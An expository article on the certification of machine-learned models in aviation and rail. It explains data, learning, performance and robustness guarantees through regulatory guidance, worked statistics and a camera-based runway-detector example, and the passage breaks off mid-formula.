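# Data, learning, performance and robustness guarantees in the certification of machine-learned models

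## What it means to certify a learned model

A machine-learned model is software whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Engineers use such models for tasks that are hard to capture in explicit rules, such as finding a runway in a camera image or transcribing an air traffic controller's instructions. In aircraft and trains, an authority has to approve safety-critical equipment before it enters service. The established methods of approval assume rules that a reviewer can read, so researchers and regulators have looked for other kinds of evidence. Much of their work concerns four guarantees: that the data represent the conditions of use, that the learning procedure generalises beyond its examples, that the finished model is accurate enough in operation, and that small or foreseeable changes of input do not make it fail.

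### Certification and certificates

*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021) uses a standard definition of certification, a third party's written assurance that a product, process or service meets specified requirements. In civil aviation the third party is a government agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by a working group from the aircraft, rail and car industries, uses the word more loosely, applying it even where no external authority takes part.

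In the machine-learning literature, a certificate is a mathematical proof or statistical bound about a model. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), for example, describes a certificate that the probability of failure is below a limit fixed before deployment. The certificate holds only for inputs inside a stated domain and does not cover fairness or explainability.

A mathematical certificate for a model can be sound even when the product is unfit for use. The limit it guarantees may be too lax, its stated domain may exclude conditions such as fog, or the onboard computer may run a slightly altered version of the model. A certifier has to judge all of this, and may accept the certificate as one piece of evidence.

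### How aviation software earns approval

An applicant for approval of an airborne system starts from its functions, before settling any architecture or code. For each function, engineers work out what follows if it fails or gives a wrong output, and they grade the severity from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic". The grade determines the development assurance level, from E, the least rigorous, to A, the most. It also determines how improbable the failure has to be. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, give an illustrative table for an autonomous aircraft:

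| Failure | Severity and level | Highest acceptable probability per approach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong pitch angle | Catastrophic, A | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Wrong latitude | Hazardous, B | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| Runway not detected | Major, C | 1 in 10,000 |

The software then follows DO-178C, the industry guidance that both agencies recognise for airborne code. Developers trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the test cases that check those lines, and the test results. Followed in both directions, the trace shows that the code fulfils every requirement and that all of the code serves a requirement.

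All of this is meant to give confidence that developers built the system with enough discipline to keep dangerous errors unlikely. It doesn't prove that the software is free of faults. Delseny and colleagues call this approach process-based certification, because the assurance comes from completing a prescribed process. In property-based certification, which they treat as an option for the future, the applicant instead demonstrates that the product has a predefined set of properties. The four guarantees are closer to property-based certification, although certifiers can combine the two.

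With a neural network, reviewers can no longer trace code to requirements. The code that runs a trained network is ordinary arithmetic, and the network's behaviour depends on its parameters, often millions of numbers that a training algorithm has adjusted. Durand and colleagues point out that different subsets of these parameters become active for different inputs, so nobody can follow the effect of a single parameter on the output. Unlike the constants in a conventional yaw controller, the values don't derive from physics or from a requirement. A reviewer who asks why a particular parameter equals 0.31 can be told only that training on these data produced that number.

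To restore traceability, developers would have to map the data to requirements. Tambon and colleagues reach the same conclusion by noting that programmers traditionally deduce code from rules, whereas a learning algorithm induces rules from examples. A specification therefore has to cover the data and the learning process as well as the code.

The gap is narrow, however. The software around the network and the program that executes the network on the aircraft's computer can still follow DO-178C. Only the step from intended function to learned parameters lacks traceability.

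### Learning from examples

Delseny and colleagues limit their analysis to offline supervised learning, in which training ends before the system enters service. Durand and colleagues also exclude models that keep learning in operation, because an aircraft would then be flying with an unverified model.

In supervised learning, each example pairs an input *x* with a label *y*, the output that someone has recorded as correct for *x*. For example, *x* might be an image of a runway and *y* the positions of the runway's four corners. A model *h* is a function from inputs to outputs, and training adjusts its parameters until its outputs are close to the labels.

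The theory treats the world as a random source of pairs, each made up of an input and its correct output, and a probability distribution *D* describes how likely each pair is. *D* is called the operating distribution when it describes the pairs that occur when the model is in use. Sampling is independent when every example comes from the same *D* and no example carries information about another. Video violates this condition badly because consecutive frames of one landing are almost identical, so a thousand of them carry much less information than single frames from a thousand landings.

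A loss function ℓ puts a number on each mistake. For outputs that are simply right or wrong, the loss is 0 or 1. The risk of a model is its expected loss on the distribution:

R(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from D.

When the loss is either 0 or 1, the risk is the probability of error. Nobody can compute it exactly, because *D* is unknown. Developers can compute the average loss on *n* examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ), and statistical guarantees concern how far that average may be from the risk.

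Developers divide their examples into three sets. They fit the parameters on the training set, then use the validation set to compare candidate models and choose settings such as the length of training. They don't use the test set until the model is final. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) notes that in software engineering, "validation" instead means an independent check that a system serves its users.

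The separation is needed because when developers pick a model for doing well on certain examples, its loss is usually lower on those examples than on new ones. This can happen with a test set too. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the company Daedalean, warn that evaluating several models on one test set can invalidate the guarantee unless developers control the practice carefully.

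### The runway detector and its operational design domain

Durand and colleagues apply these ideas to landing an aircraft by camera. Two of the three authors worked at Xwing, a company using the work to support FAA certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft, so they had a commercial interest in showing that certification is possible.

During the approach, a neural network predicts the positions of the runway's corners from each camera image, with an uncertainty for each prediction. Conventional code calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from those corners and tracks them from frame to frame. A health monitor checks whether the corners make geometrical sense, whether the runway is the expected one, and whether the estimated position has jumped. Satellite navigation and the airport's instrument landing system supply other estimates for comparison. The network does not operate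 the controls, which partly explains why a missed runway is classed as "major" rather than "catastrophic". The resulting requirement is at most one missed runway in 10,000 approaches. The authors chose this figure to illustrate the method, and no regulator set it.

The training set has 23,442 real images from 45 flights and 5,000 synthetic images. Ten other flights supplied the 4,067 validation images, and nine supplied the 3,488 test images. No landing contributes images to both the training set and the test set, and under the proposed access policy, a certification team keeps the test set from the developers. However, the requirement is stated in approaches rather than images, and nine flights contain very few approaches compared with the 10,000 in the requirement.

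The operational design domain, or ODD, is the stated conditions under which the designers intend a system to work. Durand and colleagues want an exhaustive list of these conditions, such as location, weather, time of day and type of runway, with the expected proportion of each. For their demonstration they reduce the ODD to two quantities. The glide slope angle follows a normal distribution around 3 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.3 and cut-offs at 1 and 7 degrees. The distance to the runway ranges from 0 to 4 nautical miles, and short distances are the most frequent.

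Even a careful ODD does not determine the operating distribution. It may specify how often the aircraft lands at dusk in rain, but images of those landings can still vary, with some showing glare on wet tarmac and others a maintenance truck near the threshold. Two data sets can match the ODD on every listed condition and still differ in ways that nobody thought to list.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) observes that EASA makes the ODD central to its approach but gives developers no further guidance on how to define it. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) gives a related caution about a network that detects other aircraft in flight. The network's statistical guarantees apply to the domain that the collected data characterise. That domain may be smaller than the one in the applicant's documents.

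### The four guarantees, stated exactly

Let *D* be the operating distribution, and let 1 − δ be the confidence level, which is the probability, over the draw of the sample, that a stated bound holds.

- Data: for every region in a stated division of the ODD, the data set contains at least a stated number of correctly labelled examples, and the region's share of the data, after any stated weighting, lies within a stated tolerance of its share of operation.
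- Learning: with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of *n* independent training examples from *D*, the model that the learning procedure returns has a risk on *D* no greater than its average loss on those examples plus a stated margin ε.
- Performance: for one fixed model, a method of computing an upper limit from *m* independent test examples gives, with probability at least 1 − δ over their draw from *D*, a limit no lower than the model's risk on *D*, and the limit actually obtained meets the requirement.
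- Robustness: for every input *x* in a stated set and every input *x′* within a stated distance *r* of *x*, the model's output on *x′* is correct or, in a weaker version, the same as its output on *x*.

The data guarantee does not involve a model. The learning guarantee is about a procedure, and its probability is over the random draw of the training sample. The performance guarantee applies to a model however it was made, even if a person wrote it by hand. In the runway case, each test example has to be a whole approach, with a loss of 1 if the detector misses the runway. A claim of "at most one miss in 10,000 approaches, with 99% confidence" therefore contains two probabilities, one over approaches and one over the random draw of the test sample.

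Local robustness involves no probability, and a single counterexample refutes it. Delseny and colleagues distinguish it from global robustness, which they define as a system's ability to still perform its function when it receives abnormal or unknown inputs.

Meeting one guarantee implies little about the others. Suppose a detector reports "no runway" for every image, and every image contains a runway. The detector is useless because it misses every runway, but its training data may be faultless. Its average loss on the training set and its risk in operation are both 1, so there is no gap between them and the learning guarantee holds. Its output never changes, so it also passes the weaker version of the robustness guarantee.

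A detector that stores each training image with its label, and answers "no runway" to every other image, fails in another way. It makes no errors on the training set but misses the runway on nearly every new approach. The learning guarantee would hold only with a margin close to 1, and a bound that wide is vacuous, meaning that it is true but puts no useful limit on the error.

A model can perform well without being robust. A detector could miss the runway on only one in 50,000 approaches, which would meet the notional requirement, and still miss it whenever somebody alters a few dozen pixels in a pattern that no camera produces. It would then fail a robustness guarantee covering those alterations. Whether that failure matters depends on who or what can alter the image. Durand and colleagues think deliberate attacks are unlikely to affect images of a whole airport, but they still want developers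 to consider small variations because these occur in normal operation.

A low average risk also does not protect every flight. Suppose one approach in 20,000 faces a low sun over wet snow, and the detector misses the runway on all of those approaches and no others. Its risk is 0.00005, half the permitted rate. A complete test set would expose the fault if someone had listed low sun over wet snow as a region of the ODD.

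Even a large performance test does not make the other guarantees unnecessary, although performance in use is what passengers care about. A detector trained entirely on synthetic images could pass a fair test on real approaches, and the origin of its training data would not undermine that result. But a test is fair only if its examples represent operation, so the test set still needs a data guarantee. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) adds that no finite test set can certify correct behaviour across a complete and potentially large input space. Some requirements apply to every input, and an average over likely inputs does not establish that they are met.

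### Where the four guarantees come from

Most of these ideas come from European aviation. EASA published a roadmap for artificial intelligence in February 2020. In March it released *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, which came from a ten-month project with Daedalean, a Swiss start-up that develops autonomous flight control software. EASA described the report as a first major step in defining "learning assurance", its name for planned, documented evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in data and learning. A second joint project ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and covered explainability, safety assessment, and the move from the development computer to the aircraft. Cima and colleagues, who wrote up the second project, state that their text is not binding advice and creates no expectation of future approval.

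The 2020 report introduced the W-shaped development process. Conventional development has the shape of a V, descending from requirements to implementation and rising again through verification. The W inserts a second V for learning. As Cima and colleagues set it out, developers begin with requirements for the system, and then:

1. They collect, label and process data according to the requirements.
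2. They choose metrics, candidate models and a training environment.
3. They train and validate models repeatedly until they settle on one.
4. They evaluate that model on the test set, including how well it generalises and where it fails.
5. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's hardware.
6. They verify the converted model, since conversion can change its accuracy as well as its speed and memory use.
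7. They check independently that they used the data correctly throughout and that the data match the requirements.

The W-shaped process ends with ordinary verification of the system's requirements. A year-long project sponsored by the FAA used this process and flight tests to analyse a camera-based landing guidance system.

The W-shaped process lists the steps for an applicant to carry out, but does not specify which methods would produce convincing evidence at each step. EASA therefore initiated the Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project, which ran from May 2022 to May 2024 on a budget of about €1.46 million. The European Union's Horizon Europe programme funded the project, and EASA managed the contract. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis did the research.

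EASA asked Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues for methods and tools covering the completeness and representativeness of data, the generalisation of models, and the robustness of algorithms and models. They tried their methods on speech recognition for air traffic control, visual inspection of aircraft for damage, and collision avoidance for drones. The targets differed a good deal. *MLEAP Final Report* gives a word error rate of 10% for the speech system and an accuracy of 95% for the inspection system, both very far from one failure in 10,000.

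MLEAP had no separate task for performance. Belkacem and colleagues place performance verification under generalisation, and the stability of performance under robustness. Giving performance its own heading separates a measurement that developers make on fresh data from a bound that they calculate using training data. The four-part division is thus a way of ordering this work, not one body's official standard. Ashmore and colleagues instead organise the evidence by stages of a model's life, from data management through learning and verification to deployment.

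Delseny and colleagues list eight properties, including data quality, robustness, explainability, maintainability and resilience (the ability to keep operating after a fault). They consider the eight collectively necessary, but not sufficient, for using machine learning in their industries. They also point out that an applicant who demonstrates every property must still show that the properties together cover everything certification is for. In 2021 the industry had no clear consensus on a set that does. The same difficulty applies to any such list, including a list of four.

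## Guarantees about the data

EASA treats the data guarantee as several separate demands. Under objective DA-04 of its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, applicants set quality requirements for all data in the training, validation and test sets. These requirements cover the data's origin, labelling, accuracy, protection against corruption, completeness and representativeness, and the independence of the three sets.

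*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen et al., 2026) describes the checks that follow data collection. DM-07 includes showing that the data follow the distribution prescribed for the model's inputs, and EASA suggests goodness-of-fit tests for this. Under DM-08, applicants confirm that the test set covers the whole ODD and is sufficiently complete and representative. EASA sets no numerical threshold for either property.

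These objectives are early guidance that EASA does not regard as definitive. In 2025 it proposed formal specifications on AI trustworthiness and planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

### Five properties

A data set can have any one of these properties and lack another, as some invented cases from the runway detector show.

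| Property | Requirement | A data set that has it but lacks another |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | The set covers every part of the ODD that matters | 500 approaches in each of 20 weather conditions, one of which occurs on one flight in 10,000: not representative |
| Representativeness | Conditions appear in the proportions in which they occur in operation | 1,000 approaches drawn at random, which have an 82% chance of missing a condition that occurs once in 5,000: not complete |
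| Independence | Training, validation and test sets share no examples and no common source, such as one landing | Separate flights for each set, but a labelling tool that puts every runway corner five pixels too far left: inaccurate labels |
| Label accuracy | The recorded output is correct within a stated tolerance | Perfectly labelled frames, with frames from the same landing in both training and test sets: not independent |
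| Traceability of origin | Developers can follow each example back to its source and through every later change | A full log showing that every image came from one airport in July: neither complete nor representative |

Label accuracy limits what a test can show. If one test label in 1,000 is wrong, even a perfect detector will appear to make one error in 1,000, ten times the rate that the illustrative runway requirement allows. EASA lets applicants outsource labelling but requires them to set the quality the supplier must reach.

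To keep test data independent, EASA expects it to be strictly separated from training data in highly critical applications, but might accept some overlap where little is at stake. Traceability can also be partial. An applicant who buys data may start the trace later than the original recording, after explaining how the supplier managed the data up to that point. Deliberate tampering with training data is a separate security problem.

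Preparing the data can destroy a property the raw data had. If developers discard the 1% of images with the most unusual brightness, they may remove every image of a landing with a low sun over wet snow. EASA therefore wants a mechanism to ensure that the data still meets the requirements after each transformation.

### Why rare conditions need two treatments

Suppose one approach in 1,000 is in fog at night. A random sample of 10,000 approaches will contain about ten of these, too few for training or for measuring a failure rate. To make the set more complete, developers can collect or simulate another 990. Fog at night then accounts for 9% of the data instead of 0.1%, so the set is no longer representative.

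They can correct for this by weighting. If *p*ₖ is the share of operation that falls in condition *k*, and *r*ₖ is the model's error rate in that condition, then the overall risk is

R = Σ *p*ₖ*r*ₖ.

The developers estimate each *r*ₖ from as many examples as they can get, and take each *p*ₖ from records of operation. In training they may leave the additional foggy approaches at full weight so that the model learns from them, but they must use the operational weights when they estimate risk.

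*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is 4/7 × 95% + 3/7 × 85%, or 90.7%. Either tester could have got this figure by weighting the results for cats and dogs by their shares in Germany.

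Weighting makes the result less precise. The first tester's 100 dogs would carry 43% of the weight, so a few atypical dog pictures could shift the result noticeably. Weighting also can't make up for a condition with no examples, so it can make the data representative only if the data is complete.

### Describing the domain

Guarantees about the data presuppose a list of operating conditions. EASA's objective DA-03 requires applicants to define the parameters of the operational design domain (ODD) for the learned component. Some parameters come from the operation of the whole aircraft, such as weather or altitude. Others come from the sensor, such as camera contrast or blur from vibration. The permitted range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. Under DA-07, system and machine-learning specialists review the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies.

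Wiesbrock describes the ODD with an ontology, a structured vocabulary of things and their properties. In his example of a driverless train, a stretch of track is a list of segments, each with a length class, a curvature class and a direction. Signals have a type, a state and a position relative to the track. Every situation then falls into exactly one class, and each class serves as an abstract test case.

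Wiesbrock proposes dividing the domain into finer classes until the system's failure rate is likely to be the same for all samples within a class. This is the right criterion for the weighted formula, because *r*ₖ then describes every example in the class equally well. But developers would need to know where the model fails before they could apply this criterion, and Wiesbrock concedes that nobody is likely to achieve such a division systematically.

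Developers can also work in the opposite direction and derive the ODD from recorded data, as Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose. Each recorded state becomes the centre of a bell-shaped function, α*ᵢ*, which falls from 1 towards 0 with distance. The functions combine into a single score between 0 and 1:

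α(x) = 1 − Π(1 − α*ᵢ*(x)).

A condition belongs to the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. The threshold is set using held-out records so that it excludes at most a chosen share of valid conditions, such as 10%.

The method was tested on two experimental neural networks for avoiding mid-air collisions. The vertical network, which advises pilots to climb or descend, had 622,110 recorded states, and the horizontal network, which advises them to turn, had 385,925. Each network's true operational design domain (ODD) was known, so the derived ODD could be checked against it on a million sample points. Over 99% of the points that the derived ODD accepted were inside the true one. However, at the 10% threshold it recognised only 59% of valid points for the vertical network and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the domain.

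The method is conservative, which makes it more useful than a convex hull around the data. When Christensen and colleagues removed a region from the vertical data, the convex hull of the remaining points still accepted 55% of test points in the missing region. Their method accepted 4%, and 0.55% once they had marked the region as forbidden. But a derived ODD cannot be used to judge whether the same data are complete, since the data would pass almost by construction. As Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, the ODD also reflects where aircraft have flown, whether or not it was safe to fly there.

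### Counting combinations

Once developers have listed the parameters, they can measure how much of the domain their data cover. Covering every combination of values is infeasible even for a short list. Ten parameters with five levels each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations, and a data set of 10,000 approaches can include at most about 0.1% of them.

Combinatorial testing only requires every pair of values from different parameters to occur together somewhere in the data. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair of parameters has 25 pairs of values, so there are 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs of values to cover. Each approach covers 45 of these, so a well-chosen set could be very small, though it needs at least 25 approaches. Stefani and colleagues report that another EASA objective, LM-16, provides for pairwise coverage of this kind.

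Pairwise coverage is a reasonable minimum. It protects well against faults that need only two conditions, such as rain and darkness, but a fault that needs three can go unnoticed, and there are 15,000 triples of values. Coverage also does not measure proportions, since a pair counts as covered whether it occurs once or in half the data. In Wiesbrock's pet example, a combinatorial selection would include roughly equal numbers of long-snouted and short-snouted cats, regardless of their proportions in Germany. He reports that in earlier experiments on a simple example, even rough statistical models did significantly better than combinatorial selection.

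### Comparing data with a target distribution

To check proportions, developers need a target distribution for each parameter. They divide the parameter's range into bins, work out how many examples the target would put in each bin, and compare these numbers with the actual counts. The chi-squared test summarises the differences as

χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − *n*pᵢ)² / *n*pᵢ,

where Oᵢ is the count in bin *i*, pᵢ is the target's share for that bin and *n* is the number of examples. If χ² is larger than chance would normally produce, the test rejects the hypothesis that the data came from the target.

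Rejection by the χ² test is a poor guide to whether a mismatch matters. Suppose half of all flights take place at night, and the data contain 50.2% night flights. With 1,000 flights, χ² is 0.016, below the cut-off of 3.84. With 1.97 million flights, the same trivial difference gives a χ² of 31.5, and the test rejects the data. The test can also be unusable on small data sets, because it usually needs an expected count of at least five in every bin. Durand and colleagues' runway detector had nine test flights, but even two bins would need at least ten.

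Stefani and colleagues ran into the first problem with 1.97 million rows of simulated data for each of the two collision-avoidance networks. The chi-squared test rejected every parameter, even the time remaining until the aircraft are closest, which was almost perfectly uniform, as intended. The rows are also not independent, because they are successive moments of the same simulated encounters. Stefani and colleagues assumed independence between data sets without testing it.

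The paper therefore uses two measures of how large a mismatch is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is Σ P log(P/Q), where P is the target's share for a bin and Q is the share in the data. It is zero for a perfect match, and a value of 0.5 or more counts as a failure. An empty bin would make it infinite, so empty bins are given a share of one in a million. An empty bin then adds about 0.09 if its target share is 1%. Cramér's V rescales χ² to remove the effect of sample size, and a value of 0.4 or more counts as a failure. Both limits are the paper's own suggestions, based on conventions in statistics.

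| Parameter | Assumed target | Share of bins with data | Divergence | Cramér's V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relative altitude | Normal | 89.65% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
| Own vertical speed | Normal | 64.35% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) |
| Time to closest point, vertical network | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |
| Range to the other aircraft | Uniform | 100% | 0.024 (excellent) | 0.021 (excellent) |
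| Relative heading | Uniform | 95.29% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.56 (fail) |

The relative altitude data cover almost 90% of the bins, but not in the target proportions. They cluster within 500 feet of zero, whereas the target spreads across 2,800 feet in each direction. Under the proposed rule, every bin must first contain at least one example, and then both measures must stay within agreed limits. Four of the eight parameters tested pass.

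The values of V need caution because they may not follow the printed formula. Stefani and colleagues define V here as the square root of χ²/*n*. With at most 1.97 million rows, a V of 0.0013 would mean a χ² of about 3.3, but a test with 100 bins rejects only above 123. The figures make sense if the calculation also divided χ² by the number of bins minus one. In that case, the printed formula would give a V about ten times larger for these parameters. Relative altitude would score 1.7 and fail, and range would drop from "excellent" to "moderate". Much of the apparent disagreement between the two measures would disappear.

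### Conditions that occur together

Stefani and colleagues compare one parameter at a time and leave the joint distribution out of their scope. A data set can pass such a comparison perfectly and still be badly unrepresentative. Suppose night and rain each occur on half of all approaches, both in operation and in the data:

| Condition | Share of operation | Share of data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dry day | 25% | 0% |
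| Rainy day | 25% | 50% |
| Dry night | 25% | 50% |
| Rainy night | 25% | 0% |

Any test on night alone or rain alone will find an exact match between these data and operation. But a detector that misses the runway on every rainy night, and never otherwise, would have a 25% risk in operation but make no errors on these data.

A check for pairwise coverage would catch this case because the pair "night and rain" is missing, but it can miss the absence of a combination of three conditions. Suppose short runways are a third condition, also present on half of all approaches, and the three conditions are independent in operation. The data could contain four equally common kinds of approach: one with none of the conditions, and three with a different two of them. Each condition would then occur half the time and each pair a quarter of the time, as in operation. But the data would contain no approaches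 with all three conditions, which make up one in eight approaches in operation.

Developers could avoid the problem by specifying the whole joint distribution, but the information is hard to get. Weather services know how often it rains, and airlines know how many flights land at night. If 30% of approaches are at night and 20% are in rain, anywhere from 0% to 20% of approaches could be on rainy nights.

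Wiesbrock's method is one way to fill this gap. The developer specifies the distribution of each parameter separately, then describes the dependencies between parameters as functions. One such dependency is that regional railway lines have more and sharper curves than high-speed lines. Algorithms then complete the specification to form a Bayesian network, which expresses a joint distribution as a chain of conditional probabilities. A conventional network needs a table of these probabilities at every node, and changing one range of values can require changes to many tables. In Wiesbrock's method, the algorithms recompute the tables. Developers can then draw test cases from the model or use it to weight tests they have already run.

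The model makes assumptions about dependence explicit, so a reviewer can challenge them, but the assumptions may still be wrong. If the model omits the fact that fog is more common at dawn, the test cases it generates will contain too few foggy dawns, yet the developer can still show that the cases match the model. Drawing cases strictly by probability also leaves out most of the very rare ones, so developers still need extra, weighted samples of dangerous conditions.

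### When the target is itself uncertain

Developers often have only limited records of the conditions a system will meet. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) combines such records with expert opinion and reports a range instead of a single score.

The experts first state the share *y*ₖ that they expect for each condition. A number *s* expresses how much their opinion counts, as if it were *s* extra observations. If *c*ₖ of *n* recorded journeys fall in condition *k*, its estimated share is

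(*s* *y*ₖ + *c*ₖ) / (*s* + *n*).

The right value of *s* is unknown, so the estimate is calculated with a low and a high one. Suppose experts expect fog on 10% of flights, and the records show it on 2 flights out of 50. The estimate is then 4.5% if *s* is 5 and 5.7% if *s* is 20. If the records show fog on 200 flights out of 5,000, both values of *s* give 4.0%.

The next step is to compare the estimated shares with those in the test scenarios using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. This equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any group of conditions. For the rainy nights above, the distance is 0.5.

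Their worked example is a self-driving car. Weather, road, time of day, traffic and speed each have two levels, which gives 32 combinations. They generated 1,600 synthetic scenarios and deliberately over-sampled the difficult ones, by a factor of 1.4 for bad weather and 1.25 for night. The distance was between 0.00114 and 0.00452, which they read as a mismatch below 0.5%.

That result is weak evidence that the scenarios match real driving. The example gives no separate counts from operation, and the distances for *s* = 5, 10 and 20 grow in proportion to *s*/(*s* + 1,600). They would grow this way if the scenarios' own counts had also been used as the record of operation, and close agreement would then have been inevitable. The paper notes the related danger that, in practice, test scenarios and operational estimates drawn from the same data can share a bias that the comparison hides.

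The range is also too narrow, because it reflects only uncertainty about *s*. If 2 of 50 flights are foggy, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 0.5% to 14%. An applicant who reported "4.5% to 5.7%" would be claiming far more precision than 50 flights can support. The method is sound in principle, but a certifier would need a range that includes sampling error, and operational records that are separate from the test scenarios.

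### What MLEAP found when it tried the tools

Stefani et al. and Christensen et al. use the same two collision-avoidance networks, which take only a few numbers as input. The MLEAP Consortium, which carried out EASA's research project on approval methods, considered a wider range of data. It reviewed more than 80 publications and tools and identified more than 15 factors that influence the completeness and representativeness of data. These factors concern the technical requirements behind the ODD, the development process, and other aspects of data quality.

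The researchers tried the methods that seemed applicable, first on small practice data sets, then on larger and familiar ones, and finally on their three aviation tasks. The drone collision-avoidance task used tables of numbers, the aircraft inspection task used images, and the air traffic control task used speech. The methods gave results for tables and images. For speech, the researchers applied them to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from a recording, and the methods gave no helpful results. Accents and background noise are known difficulties in air traffic speech, so developers badly need such a check for it.

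No method that the consortium tested could isolate even a subset of the influencing factors, though ideally a method would isolate each one. Most of the tools had been designed for other purposes. Developers can therefore infer from a poor score that something is wrong with the data, but not whether to redraw the ODD, collect more examples or correct the labels. The consortium concluded that every method still requires rigorous expert analysis and that none is sufficient alone. It still called the results encouraging because it had to dismiss only a few methods.

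### Unlisted conditions and unmeasured targets

Data can match operating conditions on every listed parameter and still differ in some unlisted way, such as the glare or the maintenance truck in the runway example. If all the night images came from new cameras, but half the fleet has old cameras with scratched lenses, no calculation on the listed parameters will reveal the problem.

Expert review reduces this risk, especially if it includes people who work with the equipment daily. The MLEAP Consortium also recommends using the trained model's behaviour as feedback on the data. For example, a cluster of unexplained errors may lead developers to a parameter they had missed. Neither expert review nor the model's behaviour can show that the list of parameters is complete.

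How much an unlisted condition matters depends on the requirement. A condition that occurs on one approach in a million can add at most one in a million to the risk. That is 1% of the illustrative limit of one missed runway in 10,000 approaches, although a hundred such conditions could use up the whole limit. For a catastrophic failure with a limit of one in 1,000,000,000, a single such condition could add a thousand times the limit. Field records are unlikely to rule out such a condition. Even if three million randomly chosen flights included no cases, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the condition is rarer than about one in a million.

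Problems with the target distribution are easier to fix, at least for some parameters. Stefani and colleagues assumed their targets from expert knowledge, and they acknowledge that relative altitude failed partly because the assumed spread was too wide. Real encounters concentrate near small differences in altitude, so the data may have been closer to reality than the target was. They suggest using surveillance records of actual air traffic instead. Comparable records are harder to find for camera-based systems, because radar can measure how far apart two aircraft were but not how often the sun glared off a wet runway.

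## Bounds on error from learning theory

A detector that merely memorises its training data will fail on new images, however good the data are. Learning theory studies the gap between a model's average loss on its training examples, R̂(h), and its risk in operation, R(h).

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on the risk that developers compute from the training data and properties of the learner. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, give the usual form. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of a training set S, every model *h* in a class *H* satisfies

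R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + f(H, S, δ).

The class contains every model that training could return, such as all the possible parameter settings of one network. A bound is useful only if the margin f is small.

### The simplest bound

Take a single model that somebody fixed before seeing the data, and a loss between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the model's average loss on *n* independent examples is misleadingly low:

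P(R(h) − R̂(h) > ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

A trained model doesn't qualify, because training selected it for doing well on these same examples. One person who tosses a fair coin ten times has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ten heads. If 1,000 people try, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets ten heads, but that person's next toss is still equally likely to be heads or tails.

The union bound corrects for the selection. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, so for a class of |H| models

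P(some h in H has R(h) − R̂(h) > ε) ≤ |H| exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √[(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

With probability at least 1 − δ, no model in the class has a risk more than ε above its average training loss, so the bound holds for whichever model training returns. A guarantee that covers the whole class at once is called uniform convergence.

The bound is quite tight for a small class of models. A developer who uses 10,000 examples to choose among 1,000 fixed candidates gets a margin of 2.4 percentage points at 99% confidence. With one candidate, the margin would be 1.5 points. The difference is small because the margin depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm.

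A neural network with a million 32-bit parameters has 2 to the power 32,000,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is about 22.2 million. With a million training examples, ε is √(22.2/2), or about 3.3. The risk is thus at most 333 percentage points above the training error, a vacuous bound because no error rate exceeds 100%. Reducing ε to one percentage point would require about 111 billion examples.

The calculation is correct but very pessimistic. It counts every setting equally, even though training reaches few of them and many compute nearly the same function. Most later bounds are attempts to replace ln|H| with something smaller.

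### Replacing the count of models

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, *d*, is the largest number of points that a class of two-way classifiers can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split three points into any two groups, provided the points don't lie on one line, but no set of four points can be split in every way. Straight lines therefore have a VC dimension of 3, although there are infinitely many of them. On *n* points, a class of dimension *d* can produce at most (en/d)^d different labellings, where e is about 2.718 and *n* is at least *d*. The bound then has roughly *d* ln(en/d) in place of ln|H|. For straight lines and 10,000 points, this term is only about 27.

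EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of the MLEAP project, notes that a network's VC dimension grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of layers. If we ignore constants, a ten-layer network with a million parameters has a VC dimension of about ten million, so the bound is again vacuous with a million examples.

Rademacher complexity takes the actual inputs into account. It measures how well the best model in the class can fit labels that come from coin tosses. If σᵢ is a random label of +1 or −1, and the models also output +1 or −1, the complexity is

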